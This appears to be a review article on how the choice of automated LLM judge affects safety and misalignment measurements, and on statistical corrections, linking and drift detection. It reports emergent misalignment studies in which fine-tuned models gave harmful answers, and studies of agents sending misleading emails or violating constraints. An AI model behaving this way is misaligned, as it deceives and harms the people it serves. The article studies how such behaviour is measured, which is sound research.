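Beyer and colleagues also re-examined a 2024 comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by Guan and colleagues. On 313 adversarial prompts, an automated judge rated o1 safe 87.5% of the time and Claude 78.9%, a significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). Beyer and colleagues estimated these figures from a chart. When people checked the answers, the rates were 92% and 90%, and the difference was no longer significant (p ≈ 0.38). The automated judge had underrated Claude by 11 points and o1 by 4.5. Guan and colleagues also had results from larger internal datasets, and Beyer and colleagues consider the 2024 paper's overall conclusion sound.

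Like the judges in Fiedler's exam test, this judge was less accurate on one model's answers than on the other's. Even equal overall accuracy doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each produce harmful answers half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured harm rates are still 46% for one model and 60% for the other, because the judge's errors on the first are mostly missed harms and its errors on the second are mostly false alarms. In a real case they cite, a GPT-4 judge often misclassified a particular type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models.

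The most pessimistic results come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared four judges with human labels for 6,642 answers from adversarial tests. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges often did little better than guessing. These results don't apply to a whole benchmark, because the team labelled only answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged. This left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify. That omission may explain why two of the four judges, the HarmBench judge and Llama Guard 3, did so much better in the test by Eiras and colleagues.

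Many of StrongREJECT's flags were probably wrong. The paper lists 1,437 of the flagged answers as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but gives the percentages the other way round. The counts fit better with its statement that labels became less common as harmfulness increased. If the counts are correct, only 22% of the flagged answers were harmful. In one comparison, the attack method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate once the team allowed for false positives.

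### Emergent misalignment with other judges

Emergent misalignment is a useful test case because many teams have repeated the original experiment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. A GPT-4o judge gave each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment with human values and one for coherence. Answers counted as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most later studies kept this way of scoring.

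The headline rate depended strongly on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that it was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected for interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

The choice of judge also affects the results. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored saved answers from smaller models, including two versions of Llama 3.1 8B that they had fine-tuned on odd but harmless data. The table shows the share of answers judged misaligned.

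| Judge and scoring rule | Unpopular aesthetic tastes | Scatological themes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, below 30 | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, 30 or below | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, weighted by token probabilities | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, below 30 | 8.0% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5 mini, 30 or below | 12.9% | 7.2% |

Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini as the judge more than doubled the first model's misalignment rate, from 3.7% to 8.0%. Counting a score of exactly 30 as misaligned had an even larger effect, presumably because judges often give round scores. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their token probabilities, avoids this problem because the result almost never equals exactly 30, but GPT-5 mini's API doesn't return these probabilities. The first model had the higher rate in every row, although the gap in some rows is too small to rule out chance.

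Papers that use the same thresholds may still use different prompts. Gupta and colleagues and *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) both describe their scoring as following Turner and colleagues, but their alignment prompts differ. Gupta and colleagues tell the judge that the tested model might be harmful and give it a separate label for refusals. *Semantic Containment* asks only for a number, so the judge gives a refusal an alignment score like any other answer.

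The finding that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code makes it more misaligned has held up with another judge. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the fine-tuning and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to score responses to 240 new prompts. Misalignment rose by 13.4 points on their benchmark. Of 12 open-weight models, however, only two became more misaligned in both training runs, and three others did in one. A change of judge can't explain this difference between models, because Haiku scored all of them, but its accuracy might have varied from one model to another.

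Schreiber and Goldstein rescored 100 answers with a second judge, GPT-4.1 mini, but this couldn't test whether their main finding survives a change of judge, because the sample mixed several models and deliberately balanced high and low scores. GPT-4.1 mini agreed moderately with Haiku, with a Spearman correlation of 0.60. It gave 81% of the answers either 0 or 10 on a ten-point scale, compared with 39% for Haiku. On this sample, both judges rated the models trained on insecure code as better aligned than those trained on secure code, the opposite of emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein left a full rescoring to future work.

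Domingues and colleagues used two judges, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B. For each judge, they measured how much each of eight kinds of misbehaviour changed after fine-tuning, and they averaged these changes instead of the raw scores. A judge's harshness then has less influence on the result if it is the same before and after fine-tuning. Across eight open-weight models and 13 datasets, harmful training data increased misalignment, while harmless answers to the same training prompts had almost no effect. This is good evidence that emergent misalignment doesn't depend on a GPT-4o judge.

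Studies disagree about whether emergent misalignment depends on model size. Schreiber and Goldstein found it consistently only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, whereas Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation with size. The two studies used different models, training data, prompts and judges, so nobody can attribute the disagreement to the judges alone.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026), a follow-up by a team that includes Betley, used the original judge, the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06, for all its main evaluations. That snapshot is due to be shut down in January 2027, so later studies will need another judge.

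### Differences large enough to survive

Some safety rankings hardly change with the judge. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) compared how often 13 models sent misleading or otherwise misaligned emails while acting as business agents, then repeated the whole analysis with judges from two other developers. The new rankings had Spearman correlations of 0.98 and 0.87 with the original one. The most common problem was false factual claims. The judge extracted factual claims and a fixed program checked them, which left the judge less to decide than a general question about harm would.

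In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), four judges also agreed well on serious misconduct by AI agents. At least three of the four gave the same verdict in 96.5% of runs. Letting models judge their own runs would have changed 6 of 318 classifications but not the ranking of the 12 models.

Large gaps within a study are also hard to reverse by changing the judge. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* tested whether harmful advice in a prompt made a model misbehave on other topics. With sports advice, the judge labeled 26.3% of answers misaligned when the prompt presented the advice as example answers, and none when it presented the same advice as a document. The rates from human labels were 26.3% and 1.3%. To reverse a gap of 25 points, a judge's error rates would have to differ by roughly that much between the two sets of answers. Beyer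 and colleagues found that disagreement between judges could vary by a similar amount across different developers' models. Such a difference is less likely when both sets of answers come from the same model.

A defence can also keep its advantage under a different judge but show a smaller benefit. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, Llama Guard rated the original model's answer harmful and the trained model's answer safe on 252 prompts. The DeepSeek judge also rated 246 of those trained-model answers safe, but it found a change from harmful to safe in only 146 cases, mostly because it had not rated the original answer harmful enough to flag.

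## Can scores from two judges be put on one scale?

The most reliable way to compare two papers that used different judges is to score both sets of answers with one judge. This works even if the original judges are no longer available, and it costs little. If the answers are lost, researchers can only convert the published scores, which requires some record of how the old judge behaved.

### Scoring the old answers again

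Rescoring requires the prompts, the model's answers and, for pairwise tests, the baseline model's answers. If a team released its model but not its answers, other researchers can generate new ones, but they may introduce an error, such as using the wrong chat template. This is one possible explanation for the odd scores of some SimPO-era models.

Rescoring everything in one run is safer than combining new verdicts with stored ones, even if the judge's name is the same. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Jiapeng Li, 2026), three judges assessed the same pieces of code in two separate runs, and between 88% and 92% of the verdicts matched. Much of the disagreement was probably judge noise, but a real change in the judge between the runs would not average out over many items.

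A team that can't rescore everything can rescore a part. Zhang and Yang tried to predict which research proposals the newer Qwen judge would place in its top 30%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between their prediction and the judge's actual selection was 0.78 without correction and 0.83 with a correction fitted on anchors. It rose to between 0.90 and 0.94 when they combined the old scores with new scores for 80 to 150 proposals.

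### Correcting a judged rate

If the answers are gone, researchers can still correct a published rate, provided that somebody measured the judge's sensitivity and specificity while it was available. Let p be the rate that the judge reports and q the true rate. In these letters, the formula for the judged rate is:

p = sensitivity × q + (1 − specificity) × (1 − q)

Collecting the terms that contain q gives:

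p = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × q + (1 − specificity)

Solving for q gives the correction:

q = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues proposed it for LLM judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way as here.

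In the example of methods X and Y, judge A reported a violation rate of 22% for X, and judge B reported 24.75% for Y. The correction recovers the true rates:

- X: (0.22 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.17 / 0.85 = 20%
- Y: (0.2475 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.0975 / 0.65 = 15%

Y is now correctly ahead. The same formula works for win rates if the judge picks a winner for each prompt. A "true positive" is then a prompt on which people prefer the model's answer to the baseline's.

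In practice, a team has to estimate the sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of human labels, and the division magnifies any error in those estimates. If a judge scores n answers, and people have labelled m₁ violations and m₀ harmless answers to measure its accuracy, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately:

√[p(1 − p)/n + q² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ + (1 − q)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

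The table applies this to a true rate of 20%, with 1,000 judged answers and 100 labels of each kind.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Denominator | Judged rate | Standard error of the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 each | 0.9 | 23% | 2.5 points |
| 0.80 each | 0.6 | 32% | 6.0 points |
| 0.65 each | 0.3 | 41% | 14 points |
| 0.55 each | 0.1 | 47% | 44 points |

A judge that guesses has a denominator of zero, and no correction can recover the true rate from its verdicts.

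With the same numbers of answers and labels, the standard error is 2.7 points for X and 5.2 for Y. The gap between X and Y is 5 points, with a standard error of 5.8, so a team couldn't tell which method was safer. If the team knew both judges' error rates exactly, the standard error of the gap would be 2.6 points, and a 5-point gap would still fall just short of significance.

Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the labels, and a way to divide the labelling budget between harmless answers and violations. When violations are rare, labels on harmless answers help more. For judge B, labelling 150 harmless answers and 50 violations, instead of 100 of each, would reduce the standard error for Y from 5.2 to 4.5 points.

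The correction can produce a negative rate. If a safety judge has an estimated specificity of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.90 but flags only 3% of a model's answers, the formula gives (0.03 − 0.05) / 0.85 = −2.4%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a real case, in which a judge checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

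### When error rates depend on the model

The correction assumes that the judge is as accurate on the answers under test as it was on the labelled ones. Fiedler examined what happens when this is false. He used the exam questions on which two judges had wrongly ranked Gemma 3 12B below Qwen 2.5 7B in biology. The judges read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether that reasoning led to the correct answer.

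Fiedler proposes two diagnostics, J and ΔJ. J is the denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, and shows how well the judge separates correct answers from incorrect ones. ΔJ is the difference in J between two models' answers. If ΔJ is far from zero, the two models shouldn't share one correction.

He used a third of the questions to measure the judges' error rates. For the shared correction, he measured those rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models, as a team might if it had labels for its current model but not for a new one. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

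| Subject and judge | True lead | Judge's verdicts | Shared correction | Separate corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | 4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.6 to 7.2) |

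The shared correction made every gap worse. When both models are assumed to have the same error rates, the specificity terms cancel, and the corrected gap is the judged gap divided by J. For Mistral Large in biology, J was 0.382 on Qwen's answers, so the judged gap of −12.7 became about −33. Dividing by a number between 0 and 1 enlarges a gap but cannot reverse one that points the wrong way, and the interval around the wrong result still excludes zero.

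In biology, the diagnostics clearly indicated a problem. J on Gemma's answers was only 0.09 for one judge and 0.18 for the other, and ΔJ was −0.29 and −0.35, with intervals that excluded zero. In maths, J ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 and the intervals for ΔJ included zero, yet the shared correction produced a significant gap between two practically equal models. Good values of J and ΔJ therefore don't guarantee a correct comparison.

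Differences in sensitivity and specificity can also cancel out in ΔJ. On engineering questions, Mistral Large had a specificity of 0.64 for Gemma and 0.80 for Qwen, but a sensitivity of 0.71 for Gemma and 0.65 for Qwen. The interval for ΔJ included zero, but both differences inflated Gemma's score relative to Qwen's, and the shared correction turned a true lead of 1.2 points into one of 20.8. A team should therefore also compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

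Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the biology intervals became too wide to be useful. Fiedler had more success with PPI++, a method that starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to refine them:

estimate = average human label + λ × (judge's average on the other answers − judge's average on the labelled answers)

The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is poor, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. PPI++ estimated the maths gap to be within a point of zero and correctly placed Gemma ahead in biology, but by 14 or 15 points instead of 4.8. The overestimate was nearly the same with both judges, so the shared set of labelled questions may have favoured Gemma by chance. PPI++ needs labels for each model's own answers, so it can't be used for an old paper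 whose answers are lost.

Jiapeng Li found a similar problem when one version of a system replaces another. He took 20 pairs of older and newer coding agents from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark where software tests decide whether an agent has fixed a bug. Three judges assessed the code without running it. Li measured each judge's error rates on the older agent and used them to correct the newer agent's score. The correction raised the average error in the estimated gap between the two agents from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse.

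One cause was that the judges accepted many failed fixes, which made J low (medians between 0.19 and 0.38). They also accepted failed fixes more often when the fixes came from stronger agents. In simulations where errors didn't depend on the agent, the correction multiplied the average error by 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data, so noise explains only part of the increase. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, did much better on the incomplete data available for it, where the error rose from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

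Using labels from both agents avoids this bias, but then the judge adds little precision. With 80 labelled tasks per pair, the average 95% interval was 14.9 points wide with labels alone and 14.2 with PPI++.

### Converting numerical scores

A judge that rates answers from 1 to 10 has no single sensitivity or specificity, so researchers convert its scale instead. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) recommends running each new judge on an anchor set and matching the mean and standard deviation (SD) of its scores to those of human scores:

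converted score = human mean + (judge's score − judge's mean) × human SD / judge's SD

Suppose people give the anchors a mean score of 6 with an SD of 2, and the judge gives them a mean of 7 with an SD of 1. On the human scale, a score of 8 from the judge stays 8, but a 6 becomes 4. The means and SDs must come from the anchors, because matching the scores of a new model's answers to those of an old model's would erase any real difference between the models.

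*Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) adapts a more flexible conversion from educational testing, called equipercentile matching. For example, a score higher than 70% of the judge's scores becomes the score higher than 70% of the human ones. This can correct the scores of a judge that is lenient with weak answers and harsh with strong ones.

Sunkavalli compared such conversions on the Portuguese essays, which have scores from 0 to 1,000. The table shows the typical error against human scores on essays that weren't used for fitting, averaged over 12 judges.

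| Conversion, fitted on 100 essays | Typical error |
|---|---|
| None | 191 points |
| Add a constant | 160 points |
| Match mean and SD or fit a similar straight line | 154 points |
| Equipercentile matching | 178 points |

Adding a constant reduced the error to 167 points, and ten essays were enough to estimate that constant. Equipercentile matching did worse because it overfitted the 100 anchors. Most of the error remained under every method.

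Conversion worked much better for averages than for individual essays. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 would have made a group of essays appear 133 points worse. After Sunkavalli anchored each version on 100 human-scored essays, the apparent decline averaged 0.1 points, though a team using a single set of anchors could expect an error of about 7 points. The remaining disagreement on individual essays fits Zhang and Yang's finding that one formula can correct an average but can't predict how individual scores will change.

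These individual errors matter when a score has a cut-off. With a pass mark of 600, one strict judge wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After conversion, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so 26% of its decisions were still wrong. An alignment score that counts answers below 30 as misaligned could have the same problem.

### Has the judge changed, or the system?

An organisation that runs the same evaluation for months faces a related problem. If scores fall, its system may have got worse or its judge may have become stricter. Yitao Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, describes a way to tell these apart:

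1. Choose a fixed anchor set with human labels. Li used 200 items. Before monitoring starts, have the judge score them all and record the average gap between its scores and the human labels.
2. While the system is in use, regularly pick a random anchor and have the current judge score it again. Li did this once for every five new items.
3. Keep a running total of the evidence that the gap has changed. The total starts at 1, and each anchor multiplies it by a factor:

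   factor = 1 + λ × (starting gap − current gap)

Here λ is the size of a "bet" that the judge has become stricter, chosen from earlier anchors only. A second total, with the sign reversed, tests whether the judge has become more lenient. Each scoring criterion has its own pair of totals, and the procedure raises a judge alarm if any total reaches a threshold. With five criteria and a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%, the threshold is 2 × 5 / 0.1 = 100. A similar test on the system's own scores raises a system alarm if they fall. The procedure attributes the change to the judge if the judge alarm comes first or within a set number of items after the system alarm. Li's widest window was 300 items. It attributes the change to the system if only the system alarm occurs, or if the judge alarm comes after the window.

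Li rescales the gap to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the rescaled gap starts at 0.50 and a stricter judge lowers it to 0.45. With λ = 1, each anchor multiplies the total by 1.05, so the total passes 100 after 95 anchors, or about 475 new items. If the judge hasn't changed, the multipliers average 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that any of the totals ever reaches 100 is then at most 10%, however often the team checks.

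The usual practice has no such guarantee. Many teams test the latest scores against the starting level after every new observation. Each test has a 5% error rate, so false alarms accumulate. On streams where nothing had changed, this rolling test raised an alarm 75% of the time, compared with 3% for Li's method.

Li tested the method on HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot answers with human ratings, by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through. The method detected the change in 60 of 60 runs, typically after about 500 items, and never attributed it to the system. All 60 runs involved the same version change, so the result doesn't show how well the method would detect other changes. The method also needed many anchors. With 50 anchors and one check every 20 items, it detected the change in only 4 runs. On a second dataset, made up of text summaries, the full set-up detected the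 change in 50 of 60 runs.

Gemini 3.5 Flash was more lenient than its predecessor, which made the attribution easier because the system test detects only falling scores and a lenient judge raises them. Li therefore also gave the original judge a stricter prompt, which could make the system look worse. With the 300-item window, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and in every run on the summaries. In half of these runs, the system had also got worse. The rule is designed to attribute the change to the judge in such cases, so a team has to re-establish its judge before it can assess the system.

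The method assumes that the human labels remain a valid standard and that a change in the judge affects its average gap on the anchors. It might miss a change that made the judge stricter on some anchors and more lenient on others, or one that affected only a single topic. The team must also have the original judge's anchor scores, so nobody can apply the method to an old paper if those scores weren't saved.

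Jiapeng Li points out that anchors can't reveal a constant judge's errors on new kinds of output. In one of his tests, GPT-6 Sol judged customer-service conversations in online retail and put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although GPT-4o's task completion rate was 9 points lower. Claude regularly called a tool and replied to the customer in the same turn, which the written policy forbids but the benchmark's reward doesn't penalize. GPT-6 Sol cited this rule in 32% of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations. The judge might still have scored a set of older anchors exactly as before.

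### Linking through common items

Exam boards have long had to compare students who sat different versions of a test. They do this by linking the versions, usually by putting some of the same questions in both. If this year's students do better on the shared questions, they are probably stronger, and if they do equally well there but worse overall, this year's other questions were probably harder. Linking can also use people who took both tests. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses language models as these shared test-takers, since a model, unlike most students, can answer every question in a benchmark.

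Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, use linking to add new datasets to a benchmark without retesting old models. They rely on item response theory, which estimates a model's ability and each question's properties together. In its simplest form:

probability of a correct answer = e^(aθ + d) / (1 + e^(aθ + d))

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Habba and colleagues use a version with several kinds of ability. Their procedure has four steps:

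1. Estimate a and d for every question in the first dataset, using the answers of many reference models.
2. Group similar questions and keep a representative one from each group as an anchor.
3. When a new dataset arrives, estimate the properties of its questions but leave those of the old anchors fixed. This keeps the scale from moving. Choose anchors from the new dataset too.
4. Test a new model on the anchors only, estimate its ability and predict its score on all the questions.

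In tests with more than 400 models, predictions from 100 anchors per dataset were within 2 to 3 percentage points of the full scores. The anchors did modestly better than a random sample of questions. On the Open LLM Leaderboard datasets, the predicted ranking had a 0.94 correlation with the full ranking, compared with 0.91 for 100 random questions. With 25 questions per dataset, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.82. Choosing only the questions that best separated strong and weak models made the predictions worse, because the anchors no longer covered the full range of difficulty.

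*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) suggests linking two versions of a leaderboard through the Big Bench tasks that appear in both. But the leaderboard's benchmarks have answer keys, so the marking stays the same when the questions change. When a judge changes, the scores have to be linked through answers that both judges have scored.

Models that both judges have scored can also be used to convert scores, but not reliably. For example, both GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1 have scored the Mistral-Base models on Arena-Hard. DPO got 10.4 from GPT-4 Turbo and 10.0 from GPT-4.1, and SimPO got 16.6 and 11.2. A new method that got 10.6 from GPT-4.1 would be halfway between DPO and SimPO on that judge's scale, so its converted score would be about 13.5. But the standard error of a win rate near 10% on 500 prompts is about 1.3 points, and shifting the new method's score by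 that much changes the converted score to about 7 or about 20. The two judges also scored different answers, because the team that used GPT-4.1 generated its own.

Linking fails for these models on AlpacaEval 2 because no conversion that preserves order can reproduce SimPO's fall from first place to seventh. Linking also fails if the new judge gives nearly every item the same score, or if the common items cover too narrow a range, as the old Gemma judge's anchor scores did.

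Item response theory also needs many models. Habba and colleagues got unstable results on the Open LLM Leaderboard with 25 reference models and reliable ones with about 100. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran simulations under 18,000 conditions and found that the estimation methods that can handle large benchmarks may give unreliable rankings when there are few models or their abilities are not normally distributed. A typical preference-training paper has about ten variants of one model with similar abilities, which is far from what these methods need.

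## Should researchers freeze an old judge or use the best current one?

A frozen judge is better for comparing results across papers and years, while the best current judge is usually better for finding out how good a new model's answers are. Most teams can afford to run both, because an open-weight judge can score a model's answers to a whole benchmark for less than a dollar.

### The case for freezing

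To freeze a judge, a team downloads an open-weight model and keeps the exact files, prompt and software. It can then use the same judge to score one method today and a competing method in five years, and others can repeat both measurements as long as somebody has the files. No provider can retire or update the judge, which is the main reason *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026), a study of automatic scores for image captions, left out closed judges. The study also needed token probabilities that closed models return only in part, and outsiders can't check whether a closed model's training data included the test items.

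Researchers may not lose much accuracy by choosing an open judge that they can freeze. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) compared ten judge set-ups with votes from Chatbot Arena. It measured agreement with Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The open-weight Gemma 4 31B and the closed Gemini 3.1 Flash both reached 0.17, and Gemma cost $0.25 per 1,000 verdicts against Gemini's $0.47. Both κ values are low, but such votes are noisy, and the researchers reached only 0.20 when they labelled 200 prompts themselves.

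The closed judges in this test were small, cheap models, so the result doesn't show that open judges match the best closed ones. Not every open judge is a good choice, either. Skywork-Critic-70B, trained specifically to judge, had the lowest κ of the ten, at 0.08.

### Are newer judges more reliable?

The argument for upgrading is that a better model should be a better judge, especially of answers from strong models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that a judge no more capable than the model it assesses can at best halve the number of human labels a team needs, however the team corrects the judge's biases. A frozen judge will eventually face this limit as the models it assesses improve.

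In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes compared 21 judges from nine providers with the labels in three benchmarks. These were MT-Bench (2,391 pairs of answers that experts had voted on), JudgeBench (350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct) and RewardBench (2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer). The table shows how well some older and newer versions agreed with the labels, measured by κ. Position bias is the difference between the first answer's share of wins and 50%, measured on MT-Bench with every pair judged in both orders.

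| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 | 4.5 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.451 | 0.487 | 0.809 | 5.3 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 | 8.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.432 | 0.466 | 0.795 | 5.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.376 | 0.372 | 0.798 | 1.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.440 | 0.633 | 0.886 | 0.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.484 | 0.782 | 0.871 | 1.5 points |
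| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.447 | 0.603 | 0.830 | 0.2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 | 3.8 points |

Newer flagship models were much better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. On MT-Bench, where the labels record people's preferences, scores barely changed across almost two years of OpenAI releases. All 21 judges scored within 13.5 points of each other there, compared with 60.4 points on JudgeBench, so noise in the votes may hide real improvements. Some newer models also did worse than older ones. GPT-5.4 mini scored lower than GPT-4.1 mini on two of the three benchmarks, and GPT-5.4 had nearly twice the position bias of GPT-4o.

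Larger models were not always better judges. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, behind the much smaller GPT-4o mini. Open-weight judges came close to the best closed ones on preferences, with a top κ of 0.486 against 0.511 on MT-Bench, but trailed them by more on correctness, with 0.720 against 0.875 on JudgeBench. A team that freezes an open judge therefore gives up little on a test of general preferences but more on a test of difficult maths or code.

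Two features of the study limit these conclusions. The researchers switched off or restricted reasoning in most models that have it, so the results may understate what the newer ones can do. They also used undated names such as "gpt-4o" for the OpenAI judges, so it is unclear from the results which snapshots they tested.

A newer judge can also agree less with human labels on a particular task. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), an open-weight Llama judge was closest to the human labels, and GPT-5.4 was too strict. GPT-5.4 scored its own translations at 0.634, while the Llama judge scored the same translations at 0.856.

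### Why 83% agreement can mean a κ of 0.45

Papers often justify a judge by its raw agreement with people, which includes agreement by luck. Cohen's κ removes that part:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On RewardBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with the labels 90.6% of the time. A judge that guessed between two answers would agree 50% of the time, so κ is about (0.906 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.81.

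The same judge's raw agreement on MT-Bench was 83.0%, but its κ was only 0.451. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because the judge can also declare a tie. But at that rate, 83.0% agreement would give a κ of about 0.75. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, because the raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while κ appears to include them. A paper that reports only the raw figure therefore omits the cases that were hardest for its judge. If chance agreement is one third, a κ of 0.451 corresponds to about 63% agreement on all pairs.

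### Consistent judges that disagree with people

A frozen judge on a fixed set-up should give nearly the same scores every time, but this consistency doesn't show that the scores are accurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) ran two open-weight judges on local hardware. Each judge scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same answers.

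| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with human scores | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average error | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average score compared with humans | 23.0 points too high | 9.5 points too high |

Llama was the more consistent judge but had the larger errors. Disagreement among the human raters can't explain this, since their scores had an average correlation of 0.967. The two judges' scores correlated more with each other (0.531) than with the human scores. However, both judges are small, and the answers came from a version of GPT-2, which is very weak by current standards. A larger judge might therefore do much better on ordinary benchmark answers.

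Norman and colleagues found a similar problem. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest agreement of the 17 judges they checked for it, at 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It also had the worst position bias, choosing the answer in one position about 69% of the time. A team should therefore test a judge against human labels and in both answer orders before freezing it.

### Judges trained on older answers

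Some teams fine-tune an open-weight model as a judge, training it on answers that exist at the time. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how the accuracy of such judges changes when newer models write the answers. They collected answers to olympiad-style maths problems from older models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. They then paired correct and incorrect answers from the same model. A judge got credit for a pair only if it picked the correct answer regardless of which answer came first, so random guessing would score 25%.

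The researchers trained three judges on older or newer answers, using SFT, DPO or both together. These are the results for both together, on problems that the judges had not seen in training:

| Judge | Trained on older, tested on older | Trained on older, tested on newer | Trained on newer, tested on newer | Trained on newer, tested on older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% | 57.6% |
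| Ministral 8B | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 58.8% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% | 68.5% |

Judges trained on older answers scored 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on newer ones across all nine combinations of judge and training method. Outdated training probably does not explain all of this drop, because newer models' answers seem to be harder to judge. The same three models without any judge training also scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on the newer answers, even though the problems were identical. An ordinary open-weight judge can therefore become less accurate because the models it assesses have improved.

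Retraining isolates the effect of outdated training better, because it compares two judges on the same newer answers. Judges trained on newer answers did better in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. On a second dataset of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, the gains were 1.3 to 4.4 points.

Judges trained on newer answers handled older ones better than the reverse. On older answers, they scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than judges trained on those older answers. Singh and colleagues conclude that a retrained judge can replace its predecessor with little loss. That holds for accuracy, but not necessarily for individual verdicts, and the largest judge lost 1.6 to 2.9 points on older answers with every training method.

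Training an old judge further on newer answers improved it less than training a new judge only on newer answers. With DPO, further training under the better of two settings raised accuracy on newer answers by 4.5 points for Llama and by at most 0.7 points for the other two judges. Training only on newer answers raised it by 7.0 points for Llama and by at least 4.3 points for the others.

### What freezing leaves open

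A change in software, hardware or numerical precision can flip a judge's close verdicts even if its weights stay the same. Norman and colleagues called seven open-weight judges through one hosting company at temperature 0, and test-retest agreement on MT-Bench ranged from 0.888 to 0.992. The closed judges had almost the same range, so the hosted open-weight judges were no more repeatable than the closed ones.

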